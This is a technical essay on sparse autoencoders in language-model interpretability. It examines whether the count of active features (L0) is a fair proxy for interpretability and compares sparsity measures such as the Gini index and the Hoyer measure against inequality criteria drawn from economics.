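# Counting active features as a proxy for interpretability

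## What is counted when active features are counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a large set called the dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can look at a feature and say what it stands for, which is rarely possible with the raw internals of a language model. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features or more, far too many for people to judge one by one. Researchers therefore rely on a number that a computer can produce immediately, the count of features active at a time. They call this count L0 and often treat a low value as a sign that the result is interpretable.

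### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and researchers loosely call each position in that list a neuron. Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time, by finding the texts that make each neuron's number large, mostly fails. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, and that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers call the first kind of neuron polysemantic and the second monosemantic.

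The usual explanation is superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron, and let the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose two numbers have to store the amounts of red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), evenly spaced around a circle. Each mixture is the sum of these directions, weighted by the amounts, so different mixtures can produce the same two numbers. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both become (1/3, 0). If each colour may use at most two of the three ingredients, colours such as salmon and white are excluded, and every remaining colour has its own pair of numbers.

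Superposition works when each input contains few of the possible concepts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state the condition as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than total features. Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered it unclear whether the idea is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

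### From activations to a code and back

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes the activations for one token, a list *a*, and works in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each of the *m* features in the dictionary, where *m*, the dictionary width, is much larger than the number of neurons:

fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · (a − b) + cⱼ)

Here wⱼ is a list of learned weights for feature *j*, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, b and cⱼ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number fⱼ is the feature's activation. All *m* activations together form the code, and in a working SAE nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the code, using one learned direction vⱼ per feature:

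â = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature's activation as a measure of how much of the feature an input uses, and its direction as specifying what the feature represents.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give its general form, which apart from an optional term that keeps features from falling permanently silent is

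loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE paper, used the sum of the activations as S, one of several substitutes for the count of active features. Other designs replace S with a limit on that count. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that the Qwen Team trained on its own language models, keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, these SAEs represent the 5,120 numbers for each token with a dictionary of about 80,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 can be active, depending on the version.

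Counting active features would be meaningless without some pressure towards sparsity. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when there are more features than neurons, many different codes add up to the same list, and a preference for few features singles one out. In the colour example, an SAE that receives the spot (1/3, 0) can account for it with a little red, or with a lot of red and a fair amount of green and blue. The sparsity term favours the little red, which is right if the colour was dark red but wrong if it was salmon, and both colours produce the same spot.

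### The count and where it comes from

The active count of a code is the number of nonzero entries in it. Papers usually report the average over a large sample of tokens. Many also call the count "sparsity", which is awkward because a code gets sparser as its sparsity goes down. Ivanitskiy and colleagues lament this. The table below shows the codes that an invented SAE with five features might produce for five tokens.

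| Token and its context | A | B | C | D | E | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in a travel guide | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Lima" in a news report | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| "March" in a diary | 0 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Friday" in a news report | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| "def" in a Python program | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Firing frequency | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | average 1.6 |

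Feature A looks like a feature for cities, B for days and months, C for Python code, D for France and E for news. The five active counts average 1.6. The firing frequencies in the bottom row, meaning the share of tokens on which each feature is active, also add up to 1.6, and they have to. Put a 1 in every cell where a feature is active and a 0 everywhere else. Adding up the ones along each row and dividing the grand total by the number of tokens gives the average count. Adding them up down each column and dividing by the number of tokens gives each feature's firing frequency, pⱼ. The ones are the same in either order, so

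average L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

The average number of active features equals the sum of the rates at which each feature fires, for any SAE and any sample of text, whether or not the features are independent. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the two-feature case, L0 = p_A + p_B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features and choose how often each one fires, which gives an average count of 34.

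Dividing the identity by the dictionary width gives the average firing frequency. With 50 active features out of some 80,000, the average feature in Qwen-Scope fires on about one token in 1,600. Real frequencies are very uneven, though. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and can fire on as many as half. A feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the average count, as much as 800 average features in a dictionary like Qwen-Scope's. Removing twenty such features would lower the count by 10 and leave the tens of thousands of others unchanged.

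### Counting along rows, judging down columns

Each count comes from one row of the table and is the number of features used to describe one token. To judge whether a feature makes sense, a person has to go down a column, collect the tokens on which that feature is active, and look for what they have in common. Language models that grade features in place of people do the same.

A small change to the table can make features harder to interpret without changing how many are active in each row. If feature A fired on "Friday" instead of "Lima", and feature B on "Lima" instead of "Friday", every row would still have the same number of active features, and each feature would fire as often as before. But A would now cover "Paris" and "Friday", B would cover "March" and "Lima", and neither would have a meaning that anyone would guess. The reconstruction error might well go up, since the direction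 for A would have to represent both a city and a weekday.

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of sparseness. Population sparseness describes how the responses to one stimulus are spread over many neurons, and lifetime sparseness describes how one neuron's responses are spread over many stimuli. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both by applying the same formula to different lists of responses. The formula gives values near 0 for even responses and near 1 for responses concentrated on a few entries. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, describes the two as "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes. In machine learning, *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) also lists them as separate requirements.

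Work on SAEs sometimes treats two properties as one: few features are active on each input, and each feature is active on a narrow range of inputs. *Qwen-Scope* describes its features the first way in one place and the second way in another. The two are linked on average, because the mean number of active features per input equals the number of features times their mean firing frequency. But an individual feature can be rare and still mix unrelated things, or be frequent and have a plain role. Sun and colleagues found a feature that fires on 16% of tokens and influences the model's choice of next token. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with the letter R.

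### Why the count became the stand-in

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the practical reason for counting active features instead of rating interpretability directly. Training an SAE requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the score. Ratings by people or automated judges don't provide one, and they are expensive to collect. Counting takes almost no computation. The count has no useful gradient either, because it changes in whole steps, but surrogates such as the sum of activations do have one.

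Counting active features also has a reasonable intuition behind it. Zhang and Wang argue that a human reader could not use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term made sense. But a short list helps only if the reader can understand each term separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues explicitly require this, because a reader who had to consider features in combination would face far more combinations than anyone can hold in memory.

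The intuition has since become a premise. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls sparsity essential to keeping the decomposition interpretable, and equates sparsity with a low L0. Sharkey and colleagues had already listed the same idea among the field's implicit assumptions and warned that it may not hold.

### Three claims behind one number

Some of the disagreement arises because people who recommend a low count may be claiming quite different things for it. The most modest claim is that a low count makes the explanation of one input short. This is close to true by definition, since the count is the number of terms in the explanation, and it stays true even if the terms are gibberish.

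A stronger claim is that a low count makes each feature clearer, or closer to monosemantic. Zhang and Wang treat this as a separate matter, pointing out that a dictionary could match concepts one to one and still activate thousands of features on a single input. The altered table above shows the opposite case, where explanations are short but the features are muddled. Neither property guarantees the other, so only evidence about real SAEs can show whether they are linked.

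The boldest claim is that a low count recovers the concepts the network uses. Cunningham and colleagues supposed that activations are sparse sums of unknown network features, and they hoped to learn a dictionary with a close match for each one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a limiting case which shows that a low count does not guarantee this by itself. If the dictionary can grow without limit and one feature is active per token, the SAE can keep a separate feature for every point in activation space. The count is then 1, the lowest possible for a token with any active feature, and reconstruction is perfect, but the dictionary only catalogues the data.

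Less extreme SAEs also fall short on artificial data, where researchers know the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on their own artificial data with average counts from 15 to 45, on either side of the true 34, and tested each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature nearest to it. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.97. The count alone does not explain the shortfall, because the SAEs had only 4,096 features for the 16,384 true ones, a deliberate handicap that the researchers consider realistic. But the results do show that a nearly correct count is not enough for an SAE to detect the true features accurately.

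It is easy to move from claiming that features are sparse to claiming that they are monosemantic. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a loss with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and in the next sentence describes the resulting features as highly monosemantic, citing earlier work. The loss has no term for monosemanticity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They ask for different evidence depending on whether a study claims to have recovered a known structure, explained a feature's meaning, traced the network's own computation or done something useful.

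### A working definition of "understandable"

Testing whether a low count makes features clearer requires a definition of "clear" that a feature can fail to meet. One usable definition is that a feature is understandable if a reader who has seen some of its activations can state what activates it and use that statement to predict where it will and will not be active in new text. This definition applies to one feature the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for a whole network, where understanding means knowing enough about the mechanisms to predict behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat a feature's description as a hypothesis and test it on unseen examples, including negative ones that resemble the positives. Zhang and Wang add that the predictions have to beat an uninformative baseline.

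Prediction has to be part of the definition because a description can sound plausible and still predict a feature's activations poorly. When Cunningham and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 describe features, it described one as "legal terms and court case references", but the activations that a language model predicted from this description had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real ones. Predictions from a description about the letter W and words beginning with it reached 0.55. In the altered table, a reader who had seen feature A fire only on "Paris" would describe it as "cities" and wrongly expect it to fire on "Lima" and not on "Friday".

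As Zhang and Wang note, whether a feature counts as interpretable under this definition depends not only on the feature but also on how finely one divides up the concepts, which texts are used for the test, who writes the description and who judges it. The definition covers only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. Sun and colleagues found a letter-R feature whose effect on the output is easy to state in a few words, but it fires often, and features that do are hard to interpret from their activations alone. It could fail this test even though its effect is well understood.

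## Testing sparsity measures against criteria for measuring inequality

The active count ignores how strongly each feature is active. A feature with an activation of 0.01 adds as much to the count as one with an activation of 50. Suppose an SAE has only four features and gives two tokens the codes [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4]. The activations in each code add up to 9, but the strongest feature holds 5/9 of the total in the first code and only 4/9 in the second. If a sparse code is one in which a few features hold most of the total activation, the first code is sparser, but the active count is 3 for both.

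Many other sparsity measures do separate them. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) noted that the literature contained dozens of measures, and compared fifteen. To judge them, they drew on economics, where researchers had worked for most of a century on measuring how unequally a population shares its wealth, a problem with the same mathematical form.

### Features as people, activation as wealth

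Sparsity can be compared to economic inequality by treating each feature in the dictionary as a person and its activation as that person's wealth. The least sparse code possible, in which every feature is equally active, then corresponds to a perfectly equal society. The most sparse code, which has a single active feature, corresponds to a society in which one person owns everything. The comparison suits SAEs well because ReLU keeps every activation at zero or above, so no feature has negative wealth.

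Hurley and Rickard trace four of their six criteria to a 1920 article on income inequality by the economist Hugh Dalton. Dalton thought that multiplying every income by the same factor should reduce inequality, but Hurley and Rickard follow later economists, who decided that it should make no difference. The other two criteria come from a 2004 paper on speech signals by Rickard and a co-author. All six have since been used outside signal processing. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses them to assess measures that detect failing bearings. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) uses them to choose a measure of how unevenly an algorithm treats different groups.

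In the definitions below, c is a code with entries c₁ to c_N, S is a sparsity measure that rises as a code gets sparser, and α is any positive number.

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving activation from a stronger feature to a weaker one, while the stronger one stays ahead, lowers sparsity | S([…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …]) < S(c) whenever cᵢ > cⱼ and α < (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2 |
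| Scaling | Multiplying all activations by the same factor changes nothing | S(αc) = S(c) |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every activation lowers sparsity, unless all were equal already | S(c + α) < S(c) |
| Cloning | Joining a code to an exact copy of itself changes nothing | S([c, c]) = S(c), and likewise for more copies |
| Bill Gates | Once a feature is strong enough, making it stronger still raises sparsity | For each i there is a β > 0 such that S([…, cᵢ + β + α, …]) > S([…, cᵢ + β, …]) for every α |
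| Babies | Adding an inactive feature raises sparsity | S([c, 0]) > S(c) |

Hurley and Rickard also take for granted that the order of the entries doesn't matter.

Changing [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4] is a Robin Hood transfer because it moves 1 from the feature at 5 to the feature at 1. To illustrate Rising Tide, Hurley and Rickard imagine giving everyone a trillion dollars, so that the old differences in wealth hardly matter. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) adds that sparsity should shrink towards zero as the amount given grows.

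Cloning is the least well supported of the six criteria. Hurley and Rickard call it "somewhat controversial" and defend it by arguing that if the entries are random draws from a fixed distribution, a sensible measure should converge as the number of draws grows.

Four of the criteria contain a strict inequality, so a measure that stays the same fails them, which matters a lot for the active count. Whether a code that people have to read should satisfy all six criteria is a separate question.

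### Three criteria that imply the rest

The six criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling also passes Bill Gates. Start with [1, 3, 5]. Take a fifth of the activation from each of the two weaker features and give it to the strongest, which produces [0.8, 2.4, 5.8]. Both transfers are Robin Hood in reverse, so sparsity has gone up. Now multiply everything by 1.25, which by Scaling changes nothing. The result is [1, 3, 7.25]. The weaker features are back where they began and the strongest has grown, so making it stronger must have raised sparsity. Taking a different fraction gives any increase one likes. (The argument needs at least one other active feature. If a code has only one, making that feature stronger just rescales the code.)

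Their other theorem derives Babies from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. Three copies of the code [1, 3] make [1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3], which by Cloning is exactly as sparse as [1, 3]. Moving half of each entry in the last copy to its counterpart in each of the other two gives [1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0]. This is again Robin Hood in reverse, so the result is sparser. Multiplying by 2/3 gives [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0], which by Scaling is equally sparse. Reordered, this is two copies of [1, 3, 0], so by Cloning [1, 3, 0] is sparser than [1, 3]. The same proof works for a code with N entries, using N + 1 copies.

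Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling, given continuity and indifference to order, as Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015) show in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*. For example, adding 0.5 to every entry of [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5], which becomes roughly [1.29, 3, 4.71] when rescaled to the original total of 9. The result is the same as transferring 0.29 from the strongest feature to the weakest. In general, adding a constant and rescaling to the old total moves every entry the same fraction of the way towards the average, so the features below the average gain what those above it lose.

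So a measure that passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning passes all six criteria. Economists also require these three of inequality measures. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* lists them under other names, along with a fourth principle, that it doesn't matter who holds which income.

The theorems can also catch mistakes. Cao and colleagues write in their text that a measure called negative entropy passes everything except Babies, while their table has it passing everything except Bill Gates. In both places it passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, so it has to pass all six. (Its formula is that of the Theil index, a standard inequality measure.)

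### The Gini index and the Hoyer measure

The Gini index is the most familiar inequality measure, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it for sparsity. Sort the activations from weakest to strongest, so that c₍₁₎ is the smallest and c₍N₎ the largest, and let T be their sum. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / T) · (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini index weights each feature's activation by a number that depends only on the feature's rank, from close to 1 for the weakest feature to close to 0 for the strongest. With four features, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. For [0, 1, 3, 5], the weighted activations add up to 0 + 0.625 + 1.125 + 0.625 = 2.375. Dividing this sum by the total activation of 9, doubling the result, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 0.472. For [0, 2, 3, 4], the weighted sum is 2.875 and the index is 0.361. The index is 0 when all activations are equal and 1 − 1/N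 when only one of the N features is active.

The Hoyer measure uses two ways of adding up a code. L1 is the plain sum of the activations, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure runs from 0 for equal activations to 1 for a single active feature. It gives 0.479 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and 0.329 for [0, 2, 3, 4], so it ranks the first code as sparser, as the Gini index does.

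SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) points out that Patrick Hoyer's 2004 paper introduced this formula without explaining it, but the formula has a geometric meaning. If a code is treated as a vector in N dimensions, L1/(√N · L2) is the cosine of the angle between it and a vector whose entries are all equal. Sheng and colleagues prove an equivalent statement about the distance between the two vectors once both are scaled to length 1. The Hoyer measure therefore shows how far a code's direction is from perfect equality, and the √N terms scale the result to run from 0 to 1.

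A third measure, the pq-mean, is closely related. It is minus the ratio of two kinds of average:

pq-mean = − (average of cᵖ)^(1/p) / (average of c^q)^(1/q), with p ≤ 1 and q > 1

With p = 1 and q = 2, this is −L1/(√N · L2), the negative of the cosine from the last paragraph. Cao and colleagues show that several common sparsity measures can be written as ratios of averages, and that such ratios always satisfy Scaling and Cloning. Multiplying the code by a factor multiplies both averages by that factor, and copying the code changes neither. The ratios also satisfy Robin Hood, because a transfer from a strong feature to a weak one lowers the average with q > 1 and never lowers the one with p ≤ 1.

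### Which measures pass

The table below gives results for the measures that matter most here. The rows for the active count and L2/L1 differ from the results Hurley and Rickard published in 2008.

| Measure (higher means sparser) | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active count, negated | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Number of inactive features | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
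| L1, negated: −Σc | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Lp, negated: −(Σcᵖ)^(1/p), 0 < p < 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| tanh, negated: −Σ tanh((ac)ᵇ) | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kurtosis: Σc⁴ / (Σc²)² | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| pq-mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

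Small examples are enough to show most of the failures. L1 gives −9 for both [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4], so, like the count, it does not detect a Robin Hood transfer. It also fails Scaling, because doubling every activation doubles the sum. Lp and tanh do respond to transfers, but they also fail Scaling because they depend on the overall size of the activations. Tanh responds to transfers correctly only if its exponent b is at most 1. With b = 2, splitting a small activation between two features can raise the score instead of lowering it.

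Kurtosis, a measure of how peaked a distribution is, gets the four-entry example right but fails on a subtler one. Moving 0.01 from the middle feature of [0.3, 1, 2] to the weakest gives [0.31, 0.99, 2]. This raises kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659, when it should lower it. Raising activations to the fourth power makes the strongest feature so dominant that kurtosis mostly measures how the other features compare with it.

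The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning, and the failure shrinks as codes get longer. For a code with N entries, the measure equals (1 + pq-mean) × √N/(√N − 1), with p = 1 and q = 2. The pq-mean passes Cloning, so only the factor √N/(√N − 1) causes the failure. This factor is 2 for a code with four entries and 1.0035 for one with 80,000, about the dictionary width of some of the Qwen-Scope SAEs. Doubling such a dictionary by cloning would change the Hoyer measure by about 0.1%.

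The Gini index passes Cloning when it is normalized by N. Pastor and colleagues normalize by N + 1, so they mark it as failing. Their formula gives 0.33 for [0, 1] and 0.4 for [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the same code cloned. The formula above gives 0.5 for both.

Hurley and Rickard also ran two numerical tests. In the first, they drew more and more entries from a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and checked whether each measure settled. Only kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini did, and kurtosis settled only because, as they define it, it shrinks towards zero as the list grows. In the second, every entry was either 0 or 1, and they raised the probability of a 0. Nearly all the measures rose as they should, though kurtosis barely moved until almost every entry was 0. This second test can't distinguish the Gini index from a count, because when all active features are equally strong, the Gini index is exactly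 the share of inactive features.

### Two corrections to the 2008 results

Hurley and Rickard report that L0 passes Scaling and Babies. In the body of their paper, L0 is the number of nonzero entries, as it is in work on SAEs, but the formula they test counts the zero entries. Either count determines the other when the number of entries is fixed, but not when it changes. Going from [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 1, 3, 5, 0] raises the number of zeros from 1 to 2, so counting zeros passes Babies. The number of active features stays at 3, so the active count fails Babies. When negated so that higher means sparser, the active count passes only Scaling. Pastor and colleagues blame the L0 notation for the confusion.

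Dividing the active count by the dictionary width helps, because the share of features that are active stays the same when a code is cloned and falls when an inactive feature is added. Negated, this share passes Scaling, Cloning and Babies. Pastor and colleagues test it and report that it also passes Robin Hood and Rising Tide, which can only be right if those criteria allow the score to stay the same. For example, a Robin Hood transfer can turn [0, 1, 3, 5] into [0, 2, 3, 4], and three quarters of the features are active in both. Counting only the activations above some threshold, a common remedy for noise, makes the measure fail Scaling as well, because doubling all activations can push new ones above the threshold.

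The other correction is that L2/L1 passes Rising Tide, although the 2008 table lists it as failing. The table lists the Hoyer measure as passing, and the two measures must either both pass or both fail, because Rising Tide compares codes of the same length, and for a fixed N the Hoyer measure goes up exactly when L2/L1 does. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] lowers L2/L1 from √35/9 = 0.657 to √44.75/10.5 = 0.637, and lowers the Hoyer measure from 0.288 to 0.222.

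The mistake is a slip of algebra. Write s₁ for the sum of the activations and s₂ for the sum of their squares. L2/L1 falls after adding α to every entry if

(s₂ + 2αs₁ + Nα²) / (s₁ + Nα)² < s₂ / s₁²

Expanding and collecting terms gives (N·s₂ − s₁²)(2s₁ + Nα) > 0. The second factor is positive, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality so is the first unless all entries are equal. The inequality therefore holds for every positive α. Hurley and Rickard derive the same condition, N·s₂ > s₁², in their proof that the Hoyer measure passes. The table also contradicts the theorem that any measure passing Robin Hood and Scaling passes Rising Tide, since it lists L2/L1 as passing the first two but failing the third.

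In 2008 the Gini index was the only measure to meet all six criteria, but in the journal version of *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2009) name two, the Gini index and the pq-mean. According to Pastor and colleagues, anonymous reviewers had suggested the pq-mean. Its success independently settles whether L2/L1 passes Rising Tide. With p = 1 and q = 2 the pq-mean is −L1/(√N · L2), which at a fixed length rises and falls with L2/L1, so if one passes, so does the other. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?*, use nearly the same ratio to measure how sparse the changes to a language model's weights are, and they also conclude that it passes Rising Tide. Their proofs are not a safe guide to the other criteria, though, because their argument for Babies shows the value going up, while a lower value means sparser on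 their scale.

None of this changes which measures rank highest. Cloning and Babies also don't matter within a single SAE, where every code has the same number of entries. Hurley and Rickard note that the Hoyer measure and the Gini index both meet every criterion in that situation. After the correction, L2/L1 does too. The active count still fails Robin Hood, Rising Tide and Bill Gates, because all three involve changes in activation strength.

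### Lorenz curves, and what happens when they cross

The Gini index summarizes the Lorenz curve, which Max Otto Lorenz devised as an undergraduate and published in 1905 (Creedy, 2021, *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure*). To draw the curve for a code, the features are ordered from weakest to strongest. The horizontal axis shows the share of features counted so far, and the vertical axis shows their combined share of the total activation. If all activations are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more concentrated the code is, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the two lines.

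| Share of total activation held by | weakest 25% | weakest 50% | weakest 75% | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 3, 5] | 0% | 11% | 44% | 100% |
| [0, 2, 3, 4] | 0% | 22% | 56% | 100% |
| [0, 5, 5, 5] | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| [2, 2, 2, 9] | 13% | 27% | 40% | 100% |

A Lorenz curve stays at zero until the inactive features run out, so the point where it starts to rise gives the share of features that are inactive. The active count depends only on that point, not on the shape of the curve after it.

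The curve for [0, 1, 3, 5] is never above the curve for [0, 2, 3, 4]. When two curves are related this way, Robin Hood transfers can turn the code with the lower curve into the code with the higher one, after some rescaling or cloning if the codes differ in total or length. Every measure that passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning therefore ranks the code with the lower curve as sparser, so the choice among these measures hardly matters in such cases.

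The Lorenz curves for [0, 5, 5, 5] and [2, 2, 2, 9] cross. The weakest quarter of the features holds none of the total in [0, 5, 5, 5] and 13% in [2, 2, 2, 9], but the weakest three quarters hold 67% and 40%. According to IZA World of Labor, crossing curves give no conclusive ranking, and measures can disagree. Here, [0, 5, 5, 5] is sparser by active count (3 against 4), but [2, 2, 2, 9] is sparser by the Gini index (0.35 against 0.25).

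IZA World of Labor describes two imaginary economies with the same Gini index. In one, half the people have nothing and the other half share everything equally. In the other, three quarters of the people share a quarter of the income, and the remaining quarter share the rest. As codes with four features, these are [0, 0, 6, 6] and [1, 1, 1, 9].

| Code | Active count | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
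| [0, 5, 5, 5] | 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| [2, 2, 2, 9] | 4 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| [0, 0, 6, 6] | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| [1, 1, 1, 9] | 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Of the last two vectors, [0, 0, 6, 6] is much sparser by the count, less sparse by the Hoyer measure, and equally sparse by the Gini index. IZA World of Labor considers it logical to call the economy where half the people get nothing the more unequal one, which matches the count's ranking.

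These disagreements about which code is sparser may arise because the measures respond to different parts of the distribution. According to IZA World of Labor, the Gini index gives most weight to the middle of a distribution, while the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is sensitive to the rich. For codes of a fixed length, the Hoyer measure increases with the coefficient of variation, so it responds most to the strongest features. The active count depends only on how many features are zero.

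Even the Robin Hood criterion, which looks the least controversial, involves a judgement. Creedy considers three people with incomes of 5, 20 and 30. If the richest gives 5 to the middle person, the incomes become 5, 25 and 25. The Gini index falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and every other measure that passes Robin Hood must also fall. But the poorest person is now further behind the middle one, and Creedy points out that not everyone would call this an improvement. If the incomes were feature activations, the code would have gone from one strongest feature to two equally strong ones, with the weakest now further behind the second. It isn't obvious that this makes the code less sparse in any sense that a reader would care about.

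Rickard's *Sparse Sources Are Separated Sources* had a definite task for settling such questions, separating mixed signals, and concluded that sparse signals can be separated if the correct measure is used. The six criteria alone can't identify that measure, because the pq-mean meets all of them for any p up to 1 and any q above 1, yet its rankings can change with p. Higher scores mean sparser. With p = 1 and q = 2, [0, 5, 5, 5] scores −0.87 and [2, 2, 2, 9] scores −0.78, so [2, 2, 2, 9] is sparser. Lowering p to 1/4 changes the scores to −0.37 and −0.64, which makes [0, 5, 5, 5] sparser, as it is by the active count. Choosing p means deciding whether the absence of weak features matters more than the dominance of one feature.

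## Deciding which criteria a measure of interpretability should meet

Hurley and Rickard's six criteria define concentration, and they did not design them to measure how well people understand something. Some researchers nevertheless treat concentration as a sign that people can understand something. To explain an image classifier's decisions, *H-Sets* (2026) scores how much each part of the input contributed and uses the Gini index of those scores to judge how comprehensible the explanation is. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) states that a high Gini index among a network's neurons often improves interpretability.

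No published work appears to have tested SAE training objectives against all six criteria. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close by adding a Gini index to an SAE's objective, but it computes the index over responses to a family of transformations, not over the entries of a code. Other researchers have picked criteria to fit a purpose. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies small image changes that fool a classifier, chose the Gini index and the Hoyer measure because they meet the criteria that matter most for inputs of a fixed size.

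The criteria should suit a reader who has the code for one token and a description of each active feature, and who wants to understand what the network represents at that token. Each criterion specifies how the score should respond to a particular change in the code. A criterion suits this reader if the required response matches the change's effect on how easily they can understand the code.

### Unused features and duplicate features

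Babies requires sparsity to rise when the dictionary gains an inactive feature. This requirement has some merit, because the share of inactive features carries some information about the dictionary. Fifty active features out of 80,000 is a selective description, but if fifty out of 100 are active, the average feature fires on half of all tokens and can hardly be specific.

But the Babies criterion applies equally to features that never fire. Zhang and Wang cite an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. Deleting the other 22 million would leave every reconstruction and explanation unchanged, yet it would lower the Gini index of every code. Anyone could improve the index by adding features that do nothing. Zhang and Wang treat dead features as a defect of the dictionary and measure them separately, using firing frequencies. We can't tell from a single code whether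 an inactive feature is dead or just irrelevant to the current token, so a score for one code shouldn't reward either. Babies should be replaced with the requirement that adding an inactive feature leaves the score unchanged, which the active count already meets.

The cloning criterion requires the score to stay the same when a code is joined to an exact copy of itself. Suppose an SAE had two copies of every feature, each with half the original activation. Its reconstructions and its Gini index would be unchanged, but the reader would have twice as many features to go through.

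Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning by treating the entries as random draws. This makes sense for incomes, because surveying twice as many people should not double the measured inequality. But features are the explanation itself, not a sample from which the reader estimates something.

Doubling the features should double a score's measure of explanation length. This holds even though a reader might spot and skip identical copies, and training tends to remove them. Zhang and Wang point out that two features with the same encoder weights can merge into one whose direction is the sum of the two, which leaves the reconstruction intact and reduces the sparsity penalty. But near-copies with slightly different descriptions are harder to skip, and there is no reason to expect a score that ignores exact duplicates to respond sensibly to partial ones.

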